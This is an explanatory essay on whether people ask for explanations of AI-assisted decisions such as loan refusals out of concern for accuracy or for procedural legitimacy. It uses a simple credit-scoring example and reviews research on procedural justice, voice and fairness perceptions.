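# Whether demands for AI explanation come from accuracy or procedural legitimacy

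## Two reasons to ask an AI system for an explanation

Lenders, welfare offices and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit or bail. People who are refused often ask for an explanation, and European Union law gives some of them a right to one. Some may ask because they suspect a mistake and want to check the decision, while others may accept that it could well be right but still object to being refused without an explanation.

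A small example will help to keep the two apart. Suppose a lender's model looks at two numbers, yearly income and recorded debt, both in units of €10,000. It computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × recorded debt

and approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant earns €30,000, and the lender's records show that she owes €15,000. Her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1.5 = 1.5, so the lender refuses her.

She may want assurance that the refusal is correct, meaning that she really owes the €15,000 and that people with her income and debt fail to repay often enough to make them a bad risk. Or she may want to be treated in a way she can accept as fair, even if all of this is true. She would then want the lender to tell her why it turned her down and why those reasons are acceptable grounds for turning anyone down.

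Which of these she wants affects what would count as a good answer. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines explaining as communicating information that lets some audience reach a justified understanding of a thing. Feeling that one understands is not enough, and what is enough depends on what the audience is trying to do. Somebody who wants to copy a Lego model, for example, needs to know how the builder put it together. An applicant looking for an error and an applicant asking for fair treatment have different aims, so the same letter could be a good explanation for one and nearly useless for the other.

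### The basic terms

The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person about whom a system decides. An *explanation* is any account, good or bad, that someone receives of how or why a decision was made. *Interpretability* is a property of the system, the degree to which people can understand how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. The loan formula is about as interpretable as a model can be. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski 2026) classes logistic regression, a standard statistical method that also weights and adds up its inputs, as interpretable. The paper contrasts it with "black boxes" such as large neural networks, whose many layers of calculation are hard for anyone to follow.

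An interpretable model does not guarantee the applicant an explanation, though. Lazar traces the opacity of computer systems to three sources (secrecy, complexity and mathematics that people find inscrutable), and secrecy alone is enough. If the lender keeps its two-term formula secret, she learns no more about how it decided than she would if it used a neural network.

*Accuracy* is how often a system's decisions are right by the standard they should meet. Because it is a rate, a model that gets 95 cases in 100 right may still have got the applicant's wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes decisions that misjudge the actual outcome from decisions that misjudge what a person's features warrant. If the applicant would have repaid every instalment, the refusal misjudged the outcome, but it may have been reasonable given the figures the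 lender had. Those figures can also be wrong. If she paid off €5,000 last year and the record was never updated, her true score is 3, and the lender's own rule would approve her.

An explanation can be judged by its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it accurately describes what produced the output, and by its *plausibility*, the degree to which it seems convincing to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system with a separate component that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations will sound right, but they need not reflect what the system did. The lender could make the same mistake by sending a letter that attributes the decision to the applicant's short employment history. Many readers would find this convincing,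 but the lender's formula doesn't include length of employment.

Anyone can catch an explanation that misstates how a model with two inputs made its decision, but this is much harder with a large model because nobody can observe the decision process directly and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the systems behind chatbots, describes how researchers instead use indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. How to validate these tests is still an open problem.

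The difference between a causal explanation and a justification also matters a great deal for the applicant's two wishes. A *causal explanation* describes what produced the decision: the formula gave 1.5 for her income and debt, which is below the cut-off of 3. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. These would have to support the weight of 3 on debt and the cut-off at 3, perhaps with figures on how often past borrowers below that line defaulted, and also support judging people on these two numbers at all. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, whereas *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates them, using explanation for how a decision was made and justification for why it is acceptable. Brandes also draws on administrative law to distinguish whether an authority gave adequate reasons from whether it decided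 correctly.

Górski argues that consumers need the justification, and compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not the pattern of neurons that fired during the hearing. The comparison is a good one, but as Górski acknowledges in passing, the grounds in a judgment may differ from what actually moved the judge. Good public grounds might satisfy an applicant who wants to be treated properly, but they could mislead one who is looking for an error.

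### Three forms an explanation can take

A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the result. In Górski's illustration, an applicant aged 55 learns that age contributed 40% towards the rejection. With a black box, software has to estimate the shares, and one popular tool, LIME, does so by fitting a simpler model around the complicated one. The loan formula needs only arithmetic, but the shares still depend on the point of comparison. Counting from zero, the applicant's income adds 6 points and her debt subtracts 4.5, so debt looks like the whole problem. Compared with a borrower who earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and therefore scores 5, she loses 2 points on income and 1.5 on debt, so income looks like the bigger problem. Both accounts are faithful, but a refusal letter may well leave out the point of comparison.

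A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions, with the example of someone refused a loan on £30,000 a year who would have got it on £45,000. Such explanations are attractive because they describe how the result depends on facts about the person without describing the model's internal workings. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactual explanation has become the standard approach in machine-learning research for helping people understand decisions made about them.

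The applicant in the example would have succeeded with €7,500 more income, with €5,000 less debt, or with €3,000 more income and €3,000 less debt. Wachter and colleagues think a counterfactual should ideally change as little as possible, but what counts as little depends on how the change is measured. They accept that several varied counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one. Some counterfactuals are no use as advice because, as Górski notes, a person can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger.

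Finally, a lender can give a *description of the whole system*: the inputs, the weights and the rule that applies to everyone. For the loan model this is one line, from which the applicant could work out her own result and her neighbour's. Real systems are often more complicated. Selbst and Barocas, in *Explainable Machines* (2018), cite a credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points for the next two years. Nobody got 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. A short summary of that system would leave something out, and a full one would probably overwhelm the reader. Górski thinks formulas and weights are of no use to consumers, which seems too strong for a model with two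 terms but about right for one like the system Taylor described.

Selbst and Barocas observe that such techniques describe how a model operates but cannot address why it operates that way. The applicant could receive all three kinds of explanation and still have no justification for the 3 in front of "debt". This matters less if she only wants to check the sum.

### Believing in an authority and being right to

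Her other wish, for treatment she can accept, concerns legitimacy, a word with two senses that are easily confused. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. *Normative legitimacy* is the authority's actual entitlement, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the first sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when those who live under it have a certain faith in it. Social scientists can measure such beliefs with questionnaires, as *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) does for different ways of policing online posts. That paper explicitly studies legitimacy in this first, descriptive sense.

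People can believe an organisation is legitimate when it isn't. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect automated decisions to be especially prone to this, since people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and the workings are often a company secret. Suppose an experiment finds that a certain letter makes refused applicants feel better about the lender. That is evidence about perceived legitimacy, but no survey can settle whether the lender deserves the better opinion.

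Stone and Mittelstadt also complain that writers on the subject confuse legitimacy with accuracy. To see the difference they borrow three questions from Lazar: whether someone uses power for the right ends, in the right way, and with the right to do so. A perfectly accurate loan model answers at most the question about ends. It could still apply rules that nobody outside the company can see or challenge. And if an outside software firm picked the weights, somebody may fairly ask who gave that firm a say in other people's finances. (The terminology is unsettled here as well. Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the question of who may decide, while Lazar's "procedural legitimacy" is about how they do it. The applicant may care about either.)

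### What each motive predicts

If people ask for explanations because they want correct decisions, they value explanations as a way to catch errors, and demand for them should fall as a system's proven accuracy rises. The applicant has good reason to check how the lender reached its decision if tests show that one in five of its refusals is wrong, but little reason if only one in ten thousand is.

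An outside auditor with access to the formula, the records and the repayment histories could also check the decision for her, and would do it better than she could. If a trustworthy auditor certified that the refusal was correct, that should satisfy her, even if she never learns how the score works.

If legitimacy is the motive, the certificate does little for her, because she still does not know why the lender refused her and the lender has answered only to the auditor. Demand for explanations should then persist even when accuracy is assured, and only reasons addressed to the person will satisfy it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which draws on the political theorists Philip Pettit and Pierre Rosanvallon, describes the underlying ideal as authority that remains "answerable, not merely accurate".

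Researchers have tested these predictions, but the results can be misread in several ways. One is to overlook that accuracy is a rate. An applicant who hears that the model is 95% accurate and still wants an explanation may be wondering whether she is among the 5% it gets wrong. Her persistence is weak evidence of a concern for procedural legitimacy unless she has been assured that the decision in her own case is accurate. She also has to believe that assurance, because someone who distrusts the auditor will keep asking purely out of concern for accuracy.

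A harder problem is that some people want an explanation for the sake of neither accuracy nor legitimacy, but to learn how to get the loan. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), suggest that a decision subject may ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or may ask what to do differently to get a better result next time. Selbst and Barocas likewise distinguish between wanting respect, wanting practical guidance and wanting to examine whether the rules are sound. An applicant whom the lender correctly refused still benefits from learning that paying off €5,000 would get her approved. She would want that explanation even if the system were proven perfectly accurate, and it would be a mistake to attribute this to a concern for legitimacy. A study that wants to tell the motives apart has to control for the desire for advice, for example by asking about a loan for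 which the person can never reapply.

Refused applicants ask for explanations more often than successful ones, as both hypotheses predict, so this pattern does little to distinguish them. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues gave every scenario in their experiments a bad outcome because people are most likely to request explanations after one, and because earlier research had found that people also feel procedural concerns more strongly then.

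The same person can have both motives. Binns and colleagues draw on psychology research which found that a thorough explanation helps people judge whether a procedure was fair, and that people who think the procedure was fair are more likely to think the outcome was too. Somebody who cares about fairness may also ask technical questions about error rates, because a lender that makes little effort to be accurate shows its applicants little respect.

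The mix of reasons probably varies with the person and the setting. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter expect the people who build a system to ask whether it is working as intended, which is mostly a question about accuracy. A defendant whom a court has kept in jail based on a risk score has more at stake in both accuracy and legitimacy than a shopper refused a store card, and may care much more about who made the decision. A person's motive can also change. The applicant might start out sure that the €15,000 is a clerical error, find out that it is not, and still keep asking for an explanation.

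## Why people accept decisions that go against them

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to shorten the queue for civil trials by sending smaller car-accident suits to arbitration, a brief, informal hearing whose result either side could reject. Cases then took longer to finish. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) attributes the delay to a drop in private settlements. Few of these suits had reached trial before, because the two sides usually settled. Once people could have a hearing instead, the share that settled fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning or saving money.

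State officials had assumed that litigants cared mainly about money. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied what else people care about when somebody else decides their case, mostly in courts, police stops and workplaces. They call their subject *procedural justice*, the fairness of how an authority decides rather than of what it decides. Their best-known finding is that people who consider a procedure fair are more willing to accept the result, even when they lose. This may be why the loan applicant keeps asking about her refusal after she learns that the €15,000 debt is real. But researchers disagree about what explains the finding, and on one reading she cares about the procedure only because she cares about the result.

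### Control over the process and over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research with experiments published in 1975. Judges have to find some defendants guilty, so no court can give everyone the result they want. Thibaut and Walker hoped for procedures that would still "bind up the social fabric," a phrase quoted in *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*.

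Procedures differ in how much control the parties keep. *Process control* is control over the evidence and arguments, while *decision control* is control over the result. Two people who bargain have both. If they go to a mediator, they give up some process control, but either can still refuse the result. In an adversarial trial, each side presents its own case and a judge decides. In a purely inquisitorial trial, an official both gathers the evidence and decides, so the parties have neither kind of control.

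Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them. They left out words like "judge" and "lawyer" so that the students would not just pick the system they knew. A strong majority chose the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Later studies found the same in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial. People seemed willing to let someone else decide as long as they could still make their case.

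The two researchers gave an *instrumental account*, in which people value fair procedures because these lead to better or more favourable outcomes. Someone who has given up control of the decision can still influence it through the evidence. On this view, the applicant wants to tell the lender about her finances because it might get her the loan. That is not quite the same as wanting an accurate decision, since she might be just as happy with a mistake in her favour.

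People liked the adversarial procedure best, although it was not the most accurate. When Thibaut and Walker gave participants a fixed pool of facts, the adversarial format produced a more biased selection of them than the inquisitorial format did. They later argued that inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about the truth and adversarial ones suit conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly, and the applicant's certainly doesn't. Whether she owes €15,000 is a question of fact, but how much risk the lender should bear is partly a conflict of interest. Still, if people prefer a procedure that distorts the facts, they either want something besides accuracy from it or don't know about the distortion.

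### Accuracy as one of the rules of fairness

In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six rules by which people might judge a procedure. The definitions below follow *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988), and the questions apply them to the loan.

| Rule | Meaning | A question the applicant could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment and outcomes across people and over time | Would you refuse anyone with my figures? |
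| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | Does anything besides income and debt count? |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | Do people with my score usually fail to repay? |
| Correctability | Chances to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions | Who can change a wrong debt figure? |
| Representation | A part in the process for those it affects | Can I show you what I paid off last year? |
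| Ethicality | Agreement with general standards of fairness and morality | Is it right to judge people on these two numbers? |

Even the founding theory does not cleanly separate wanting correct decisions from wanting fair procedures, because accuracy is one of its criteria for a fair procedure. Correctability is also largely about accuracy, as is part of representation, since the applicant may know things about her debts that the lender does not. When she calls the refusal unfair, she may mean that the lender was careless with the facts. A researcher who counts every complaint about fairness as a concern for legitimacy will overestimate that motive.

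Tyler, a psychologist who became the leading figure in the field, studied which criteria people use to judge fairness. In spring 1984 he surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone and selected the 652 who had had more than superficial dealings with the police or courts in the past year. Seven things contributed independently to whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance people had to put their case, the quality of the decisions, the opportunities to correct errors, and the absence of bias.

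The quality of decisions therefore mattered, but Tyler measured it by asking whether the authorities had obtained the information they needed to make good decisions and whether they had tried to bring the problem into the open. These questions concern diligence, which people could observe to some extent. He did not ask whether the decision was right, which many respondents would have had no way to know.

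Consistency, which four earlier studies had ranked first, is not among the seven. One possible reason is that people seldom know how others fared. Only 33% of Tyler's respondents knew of a relative, friend or neighbour who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Someone refused a loan probably knows even less about how the lender treated other applicants.

### Treatment as a sign of standing

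Since the late 1980s most researchers have preferred a *relational account*, which Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind proposed in 1988. On this account, people value fair procedures because these show that they are respected and have standing in the group. People need groups, but belonging to one means giving some control to its authorities, who might neglect or exploit them. They therefore look to how an authority treats them for signs of their standing, so a judge's rudeness can trouble a defendant even if the verdict is right.

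Tyler's version has four elements, which he sorts into two pairs in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*. Voice and neutrality concern how the authority decides. *Voice* is the chance to present one's case before a decision is made, and according to *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, the authority must also take what it hears seriously. *Neutrality* means deciding by consistent rules and relevant facts, without bias. Respect and trustworthy motives concern how the authority treats the person. *Respect* means being polite and mindful of the person's rights, and *trustworthy motives* means sincerely trying to do right by them. Accuracy is no longer a separate element, although an authority that ignored relevant facts would not be neutral.

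MacCoun cites many studies in which the effect of a fair procedure depends on whether people identify with the authority's group. Such identification should matter little if people value procedures only for their results. In one study, researchers asked union members of various ethnic backgrounds about conflicts with their supervisors. Members who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision. The exception was members who identified strongly with a minority group and only weakly with American society. The view that people value procedures for their results may fit these members better.

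The same evidence suggests that relational concerns about procedure should be weaker in automated lending than in automated welfare or criminal justice decisions. A citizen may well feel that she belongs to the country whose welfare office is judging her, but a borrower may not feel that applying for a loan makes her part of anything. A scoring formula has no attitude towards the person it scores, so any respect or disrespect has to come from the people who decided to use it and who deal with her afterwards.

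How people judge a procedure also depends on whether the decision has been made. MacCoun describes a study by Tyler and colleagues in which people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one that would get them the best outcome. After the decision, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. MacCoun suspects that the later view comes partly from people making peace with what they got. Whatever the reason, a survey that asks people to choose between imaginary lending systems may find more concern with results than an interview with someone who has just been refused a loan.

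### From fair treatment to obedience

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) connected these ideas to perceived legitimacy and obedience. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991) summarises the argument in three steps. People obey the law mainly because of their own morals and because they think the authorities are legitimate. They think the authorities are legitimate largely because the procedures seem fair. Procedures seem fair for reasons that have little to do with outcomes, such as the chance to express oneself.

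The evidence came from the Chicago survey. Tyler interviewed 804 of the original 1,575 people again a year later. Of these, 291 had had more than superficial dealings with the police or courts in the meantime. The second round allowed him to examine whether people's views of the authorities came before their obedience or after it. According to MacCoun, views in the first round predicted obedience in the second better than earlier obedience predicted later views. Fear of punishment seems to matter less than many people suppose. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's summary for general readers, cites a review in which the perceived chance of being caught and punished explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

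All of this evidence relied on what people said about themselves over the telephone. Better evidence about behaviour comes from American federal courts where, as in New Jersey, litigants could reject an arbitrator's award and demand a trial. Lind and colleagues compared how closely acceptance of the award was linked to its size and to how fair the litigant thought the procedure was. On a scale where 0 means no link, the figure was 0.20 for size and 0.47 for fairness. Even with money at stake, these litigants seemed to give procedure more weight.

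Accepting a particular decision is different from obeying the law in general. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo, acceptance of a decision by the police or courts was linked to trust in the authority's motives (0.46) and to fair treatment (0.32), but hardly at all to the fairness of the outcome (0.09). The links to obedience were weaker (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 respectively). A refused applicant has little to obey, so the results on acceptance are more relevant to her.

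Fair procedures might even make a refusal harder to bear. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* (Ansems, van den Bos and Mak, 2021) describes laboratory experiments in which people who felt strongly evaluated were less inclined to protest against a bad result when the procedure was unfair. One explanation is that people can blame an unfair procedure instead of themselves. A letter that persuades the applicant that the lender judged her fairly would remove that excuse.

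Ansems and colleagues looked for the same reversal among 198 defendants in Dutch criminal courts and did not find it. About 79% of the defendants had just been convicted and given a penalty. Defendants who thought their hearing was fair trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest. This was true regardless of what they thought of the outcome or how much discrimination they experienced in daily life.

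### Decisions that people cannot check

*Fairness heuristic theory*, which Lind developed with the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos, combines parts of both accounts. According to the theory, people want to know whether an authority will exploit them, and they use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, to judge this from whatever information they have. They go by the procedure when they cannot tell whether the outcome is fair, and by the outcome when they know it but know little about the procedure.

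van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome*, tested this by varying whether participants knew what other people had received. Getting or not getting a say affected participants' judgments less when they knew, MacCoun reports. In related experiments the effect also shrank when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, and when they learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure. For *Uncertainty management* (2001), van den Bos ran three experiments in which some participants had to answer two questions about feeling uncertain. The fairness of the procedure then had a stronger effect on how they felt about their treatment.

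The refused applicant is close to the case where procedure should matter most. She doesn't know what the lender decided about other people, and if the formula is secret, she can't work out her own score. Because she didn't get the loan, she can't prove the lender wrong by repaying it. She can see whether the lender asked about her recent payments and answered her letter, so she will probably judge the lender by that. If the theory is right, people will rely more on such clues as models become harder to check.

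People may ask about the procedure only because they have no better way to judge the result, which makes it hard to tell a concern for accuracy from a concern for legitimacy. One test is to give people good information about the outcome and see whether they still care about the procedure. In van den Bos's experiments they cared less about it but, as MacCoun notes, they rarely stopped caring. This is some evidence that procedure matters to people for its own sake. The evidence is limited, though, because people can know what others received, or that an authority is trustworthy, without knowing that their own result is correct.

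In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague, participants' view of the verdict in an ambiguous criminal case depended partly on whether the defendant had received due process. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair however good the trial was. An applicant with a receipt for the €5,000 she repaid is in a similar position, and courteous treatment probably won't make her accept a refusal based on the old figure. The experiment doesn't show how people react when they know that a decision against them is right.

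People may also judge a decision's fairness by whether a human or an AI made it. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 participants, some of whom imagined being an intern in a workplace dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI system would settle. When the decision went against them, participants thought the AI was fairer than the human and reacted less negatively to its decision, apparently because they saw it as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased narrowed the difference. Judging fairness this way is risky because an unemotional system can still be inaccurate or biased.

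According to MacCoun, *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found across 45 studies that a fair procedure typically makes the most difference when the outcome is bad. But this pattern seems to depend on trust. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and colleagues (2015) found it only among people who trusted the authority. People who did not trust the authority reacted especially well when both the procedure and the outcome were good. So a lender that people distrust may gain little by treating them fairly if it then refuses them a loan.

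### Whether fair treatment causes acceptance

The most serious criticism of this research is that much of it is correlational. Someone's existing respect for the police may lead her both to think that an officer treated her fairly and to obey the law. The political scientist James Gibson argued in 1989 that legitimacy leads people to see procedures as fair, not the other way round. In a national survey, he found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions, and almost none (0.05) between fairness and acceptance.

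Tyler and a colleague replied that their chain predicts this. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06. But Gibson's account, in which legitimacy causes both perceived fairness and acceptance, predicts the same correlation, so the survey results cannot show which account is right. Hamilton similarly warns that the causal models in Tyler's book are "theories, not facts" and that other models might fit the data as well. MacCoun thinks perceived fairness and legitimacy almost surely influence each other.

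In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the view that researchers had plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police increases obedience and so reduces crime. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reviewed the studies published since then and still saw a lack of evidence for a causal connection. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* likewise accepts that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy are correlated, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts at fair policing would greatly improve cooperation. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined whether perceived fairness or perceived legitimacy comes first among young offenders, and concluded that it remains unclear whether fair policing makes them see the police as more legitimate.

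Defenders can point to experiments that vary the procedure directly. Researchers have run these with simulated disputes since Thibaut and Walker, and MacCoun cites others in which a fairer procedure made people more willing to pay their taxes. These experiments establish cause and effect better than a survey can, but the participants had little to lose.

Field experiments are rarer. In 1991 Hamilton thought that researchers could not ethically experiment with people's experiences of the police, but they have since run randomised trials. In *Procedural justice theory*, Posch used one from Scotland and several online experiments, and concluded that encounters with the police affect legitimacy through people's sense of procedural justice. The link from that sense to legitimacy still depends on assumptions, because a trial can randomise the kind of encounter people have but not their opinion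 of it. Posch also found that the effect ran through people's sense of personal power and not their social identity, which fits poorly with the relational account and seems closer to Thibaut and Walker's idea of control.

Nagin and Telep's criticism applies mainly to obedience and crime. For a refused applicant, the narrower claim that a fair procedure makes people readier to accept a particular decision matters more, and laboratory experiments support it fairly well. They give less support to merely telling people that a procedure is fair. In an experiment that MacCoun describes, the political scientist Jeffery Mondak told some participants that the US Supreme Court was scrupulous in its procedures, but this did not change how legitimate they thought the Court was. MacCoun regards this as a weak test of Tyler's theory, because Mondak could not change how the Court behaved. But a lender does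 much the same as Mondak if it only adds a line about its fair procedures to a refusal letter.

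## Whether the person was heard

Suppose the loan applicant has a receipt for the €5,000 she repaid last year, and she ran up most of the debt while caring for her mother. The receipt could get her the loan, because it would raise her score from 1.5 to 3. The formula has no input for the reason behind a debt, so explaining hers would not change the score, but she may well want to tell the lender both things anyway.

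*Voice* usually means a chance to make one's case before a decision is final. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more broadly, for any chance to give input or feedback, even afterward.

Voice can supply information that may correct the decision, as the receipt does. It also lets people express their view to someone who considers it, which is all the applicant can hope for when she talks about her mother.

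### Speaking too late to change anything

One way to separate these functions is to let people speak when nothing they say can affect the result. Lind and the psychologists Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley did this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave each of 179 undergraduates a goal for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. The researchers also gave the students relevant information, irrelevant information or none.

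Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still higher than those who had no say. Relevant information raised the ratings too.

People who spoke after the decision could not have changed the goal, so their higher ratings are hard to explain if people value voice only for its influence on the result. The relational account explains them, because asking for someone's opinion shows that it matters. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites the experiment to support the view that procedures can keep their value however well a system performs.

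But the instrumental account still has support, because students valued voice more when it came before the goal was set, as we would expect if part of its appeal is the chance to influence the goal. Their sense of control also explained some, but not all, of the effect of voice. We can't treat the gap between early and late voice as the instrumental share and the rest as the relational share, however. Asking people for their opinion only after deciding is also less respectful than asking beforehand, so the gap may be partly relational.

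Other experiments leave the same ambiguity. *Action or opportunity*, a thesis, reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates that compared having the opportunity to speak with actually speaking. Only the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was. This fits the idea that people see an invitation to speak as a sign of respect, but they may also value it as something they could use if they needed it. Either way, their ratings can rise without the decision-maker learning anything. If an applicant appreciates the lender's offer to hear from her but never sends the receipt, her record will still show the wrong debt.

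Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska (2017) looked at behaviour as well as opinion. In their economic experiment, people who could state their view before a decision were kinder to the authority afterwards, whatever it had decided. This is evidence that people like voice even when they lose, though they may have liked it because it gave them a chance of winning. Hildreth, Moore and Blader argue that voice is attractive partly because it makes people expect to get what they want, and they connect this to overconfidence.

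### When being asked makes things worse

If having a say raises people's expectations, it can also leave them disappointed. The psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues reported in 1979 that having a say usually softened people's reactions to an unfairly low payment. But when participants learned that a peer also thought the payment was unfair, those who'd had a say were less satisfied than those who hadn't. They called this a *frustration effect*. It makes sense if people who have spoken expect to influence the decision, and a peer's agreement makes it harder for them to believe that the authority had good reason to disregard what they said.

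This seems to conflict with the finding that voice helps even after the decision. One possible explanation is that the participants who spoke late in Lind and colleagues' experiment knew the goal was already set, so they had no reason to feel the experimenter had ignored them. People react differently when somebody asks for their views, implies that they could matter, and then ignores them. Lind and Tyler called such procedures a sham, and workplace researchers call the result "pseudo voice".

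Much may therefore depend on whether people think the listener cares what they say. In two studies in *SELF APPRAISAL 'VOICE' AND PERCEPTIONS OF JUSTICE* (2003), researchers promised participants one of three levels of influence over the evaluation of their written assignment, and participants then appraised their own work. Those who felt that their input was appreciated also tended to feel fairly treated. This part of the evidence is correlational, and people who were already happy with their evaluation may have been more likely to feel appreciated.

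### Explanation and control in dividing food

Lee and colleagues tested explanations and control together, using an algorithm that made real but minor decisions. They brought 71 people into a laboratory in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group had to divide crisps, chocolate, drinks and other food that they could keep. Participants showed what they wanted by spreading points across the items, and Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, allocated the food. Its algorithm multiplies together the points each person gets from their share and looks for the allocation with the highest product.

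Participants rated the fairness of the result three times on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the first rating after seeing the allocation, and the second after the researchers explained the algorithm's rules step by step and listed everyone's points and items. They gave the third after a chance to try out changes on their own screens, discuss the allocation as a group and alter it if they agreed to. The table gives the average ratings from Lee and colleagues' study, divided by whether participants had thought the first result fair.

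| Whose result, and the first opinion of it | First rating | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, less fair (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Whole group's result, fair (28 people) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Whole group's result, less fair (43 people) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

After seeing the explanation, satisfied people were somewhat less satisfied and dissatisfied people were slightly more satisfied. Some of this change may be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. But the interviews show that the explanation changed some minds in each direction. Some participants learned that the rest of the group had wanted different things, which made the result look fairer. Others learned that they had received far fewer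 or far more points than the rest of the group.

The chance to change the allocation had a larger effect on dissatisfied participants, and it brought satisfied ones back to about where they had started. Yet only 22% of the groups changed anything. Lee and colleagues conclude that showing people how an algorithm works may backfire if they get no control or voice. The study partly supports this, but everyone went through the stages in the same order, so it cannot separate the effect of control from that of spending longer with the problem.

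It also cannot separate voice from checking. Seventeen participants said that trying other allocations made them realise the algorithm's might be the best available. They accepted the result because they had tested it, which is closer to a concern for accuracy than to a wish to be heard. For others the conversation mattered more. One participant told the group she wanted an item for her flight, and another, who had previously seen only her points, decided that she should have it. The points could not convey her reason, so the discussion both supplied new information and gave her listeners something to consider.

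One man thought the allocation was "technically fair" but complained that "I never got to tell them what I want." He had entered his preferences into the algorithm by giving points to each item, but this evidently did not make him feel heard. He said things started to feel fairer once the group was talking. Lenders who assume that an application form already gives people a voice may be mistaken.

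The explanation sometimes made it harder for participants to speak up. Seven found it difficult to say they were unhappy when the table seemed to show that they had done well. One of them had received her second choice and felt unable to object because everyone could see how highly she had ranked it. Twelve blamed the participants, not the algorithm, for bad results because the table showed how each person's points had led to the outcome. Similarly, a loan applicant whose refusal is explained in terms of her income and debt might blame herself and never question the weight of 3 that the lender chose for debt.

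### Having a say with a computer

Having a say can make a computer system seem fairer, although the relational account might suggest that voice matters less when a computer decides, since a computer has no regard for anybody. In *Let the user have a say* (Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues, 2022), 138 people monitored temperature scales, and a system decided how many scales they would have to watch in the last round. Participants who could tell the system how many they wanted thought it was fairer than those who could not. People who thought it was fairer also trusted it more and were more satisfied with the job.

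Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier (2025), in *Control!*, compared computers with people in two studies of 108 participants each. Participants read about a decision at work that either a human or a computer made, with or without asking the employee's opinion. They reported more trust and satisfaction when the employee was asked, whichever made the decision. Participants' sense of control statistically explained this effect, which favours the instrumental account. But the situations were imagined, and feeling in control is not the same as having influence. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustment allowed was too small to improve its forecasts much.

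A legal hearing seems to help in a similar way. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing before an AI judge narrows the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

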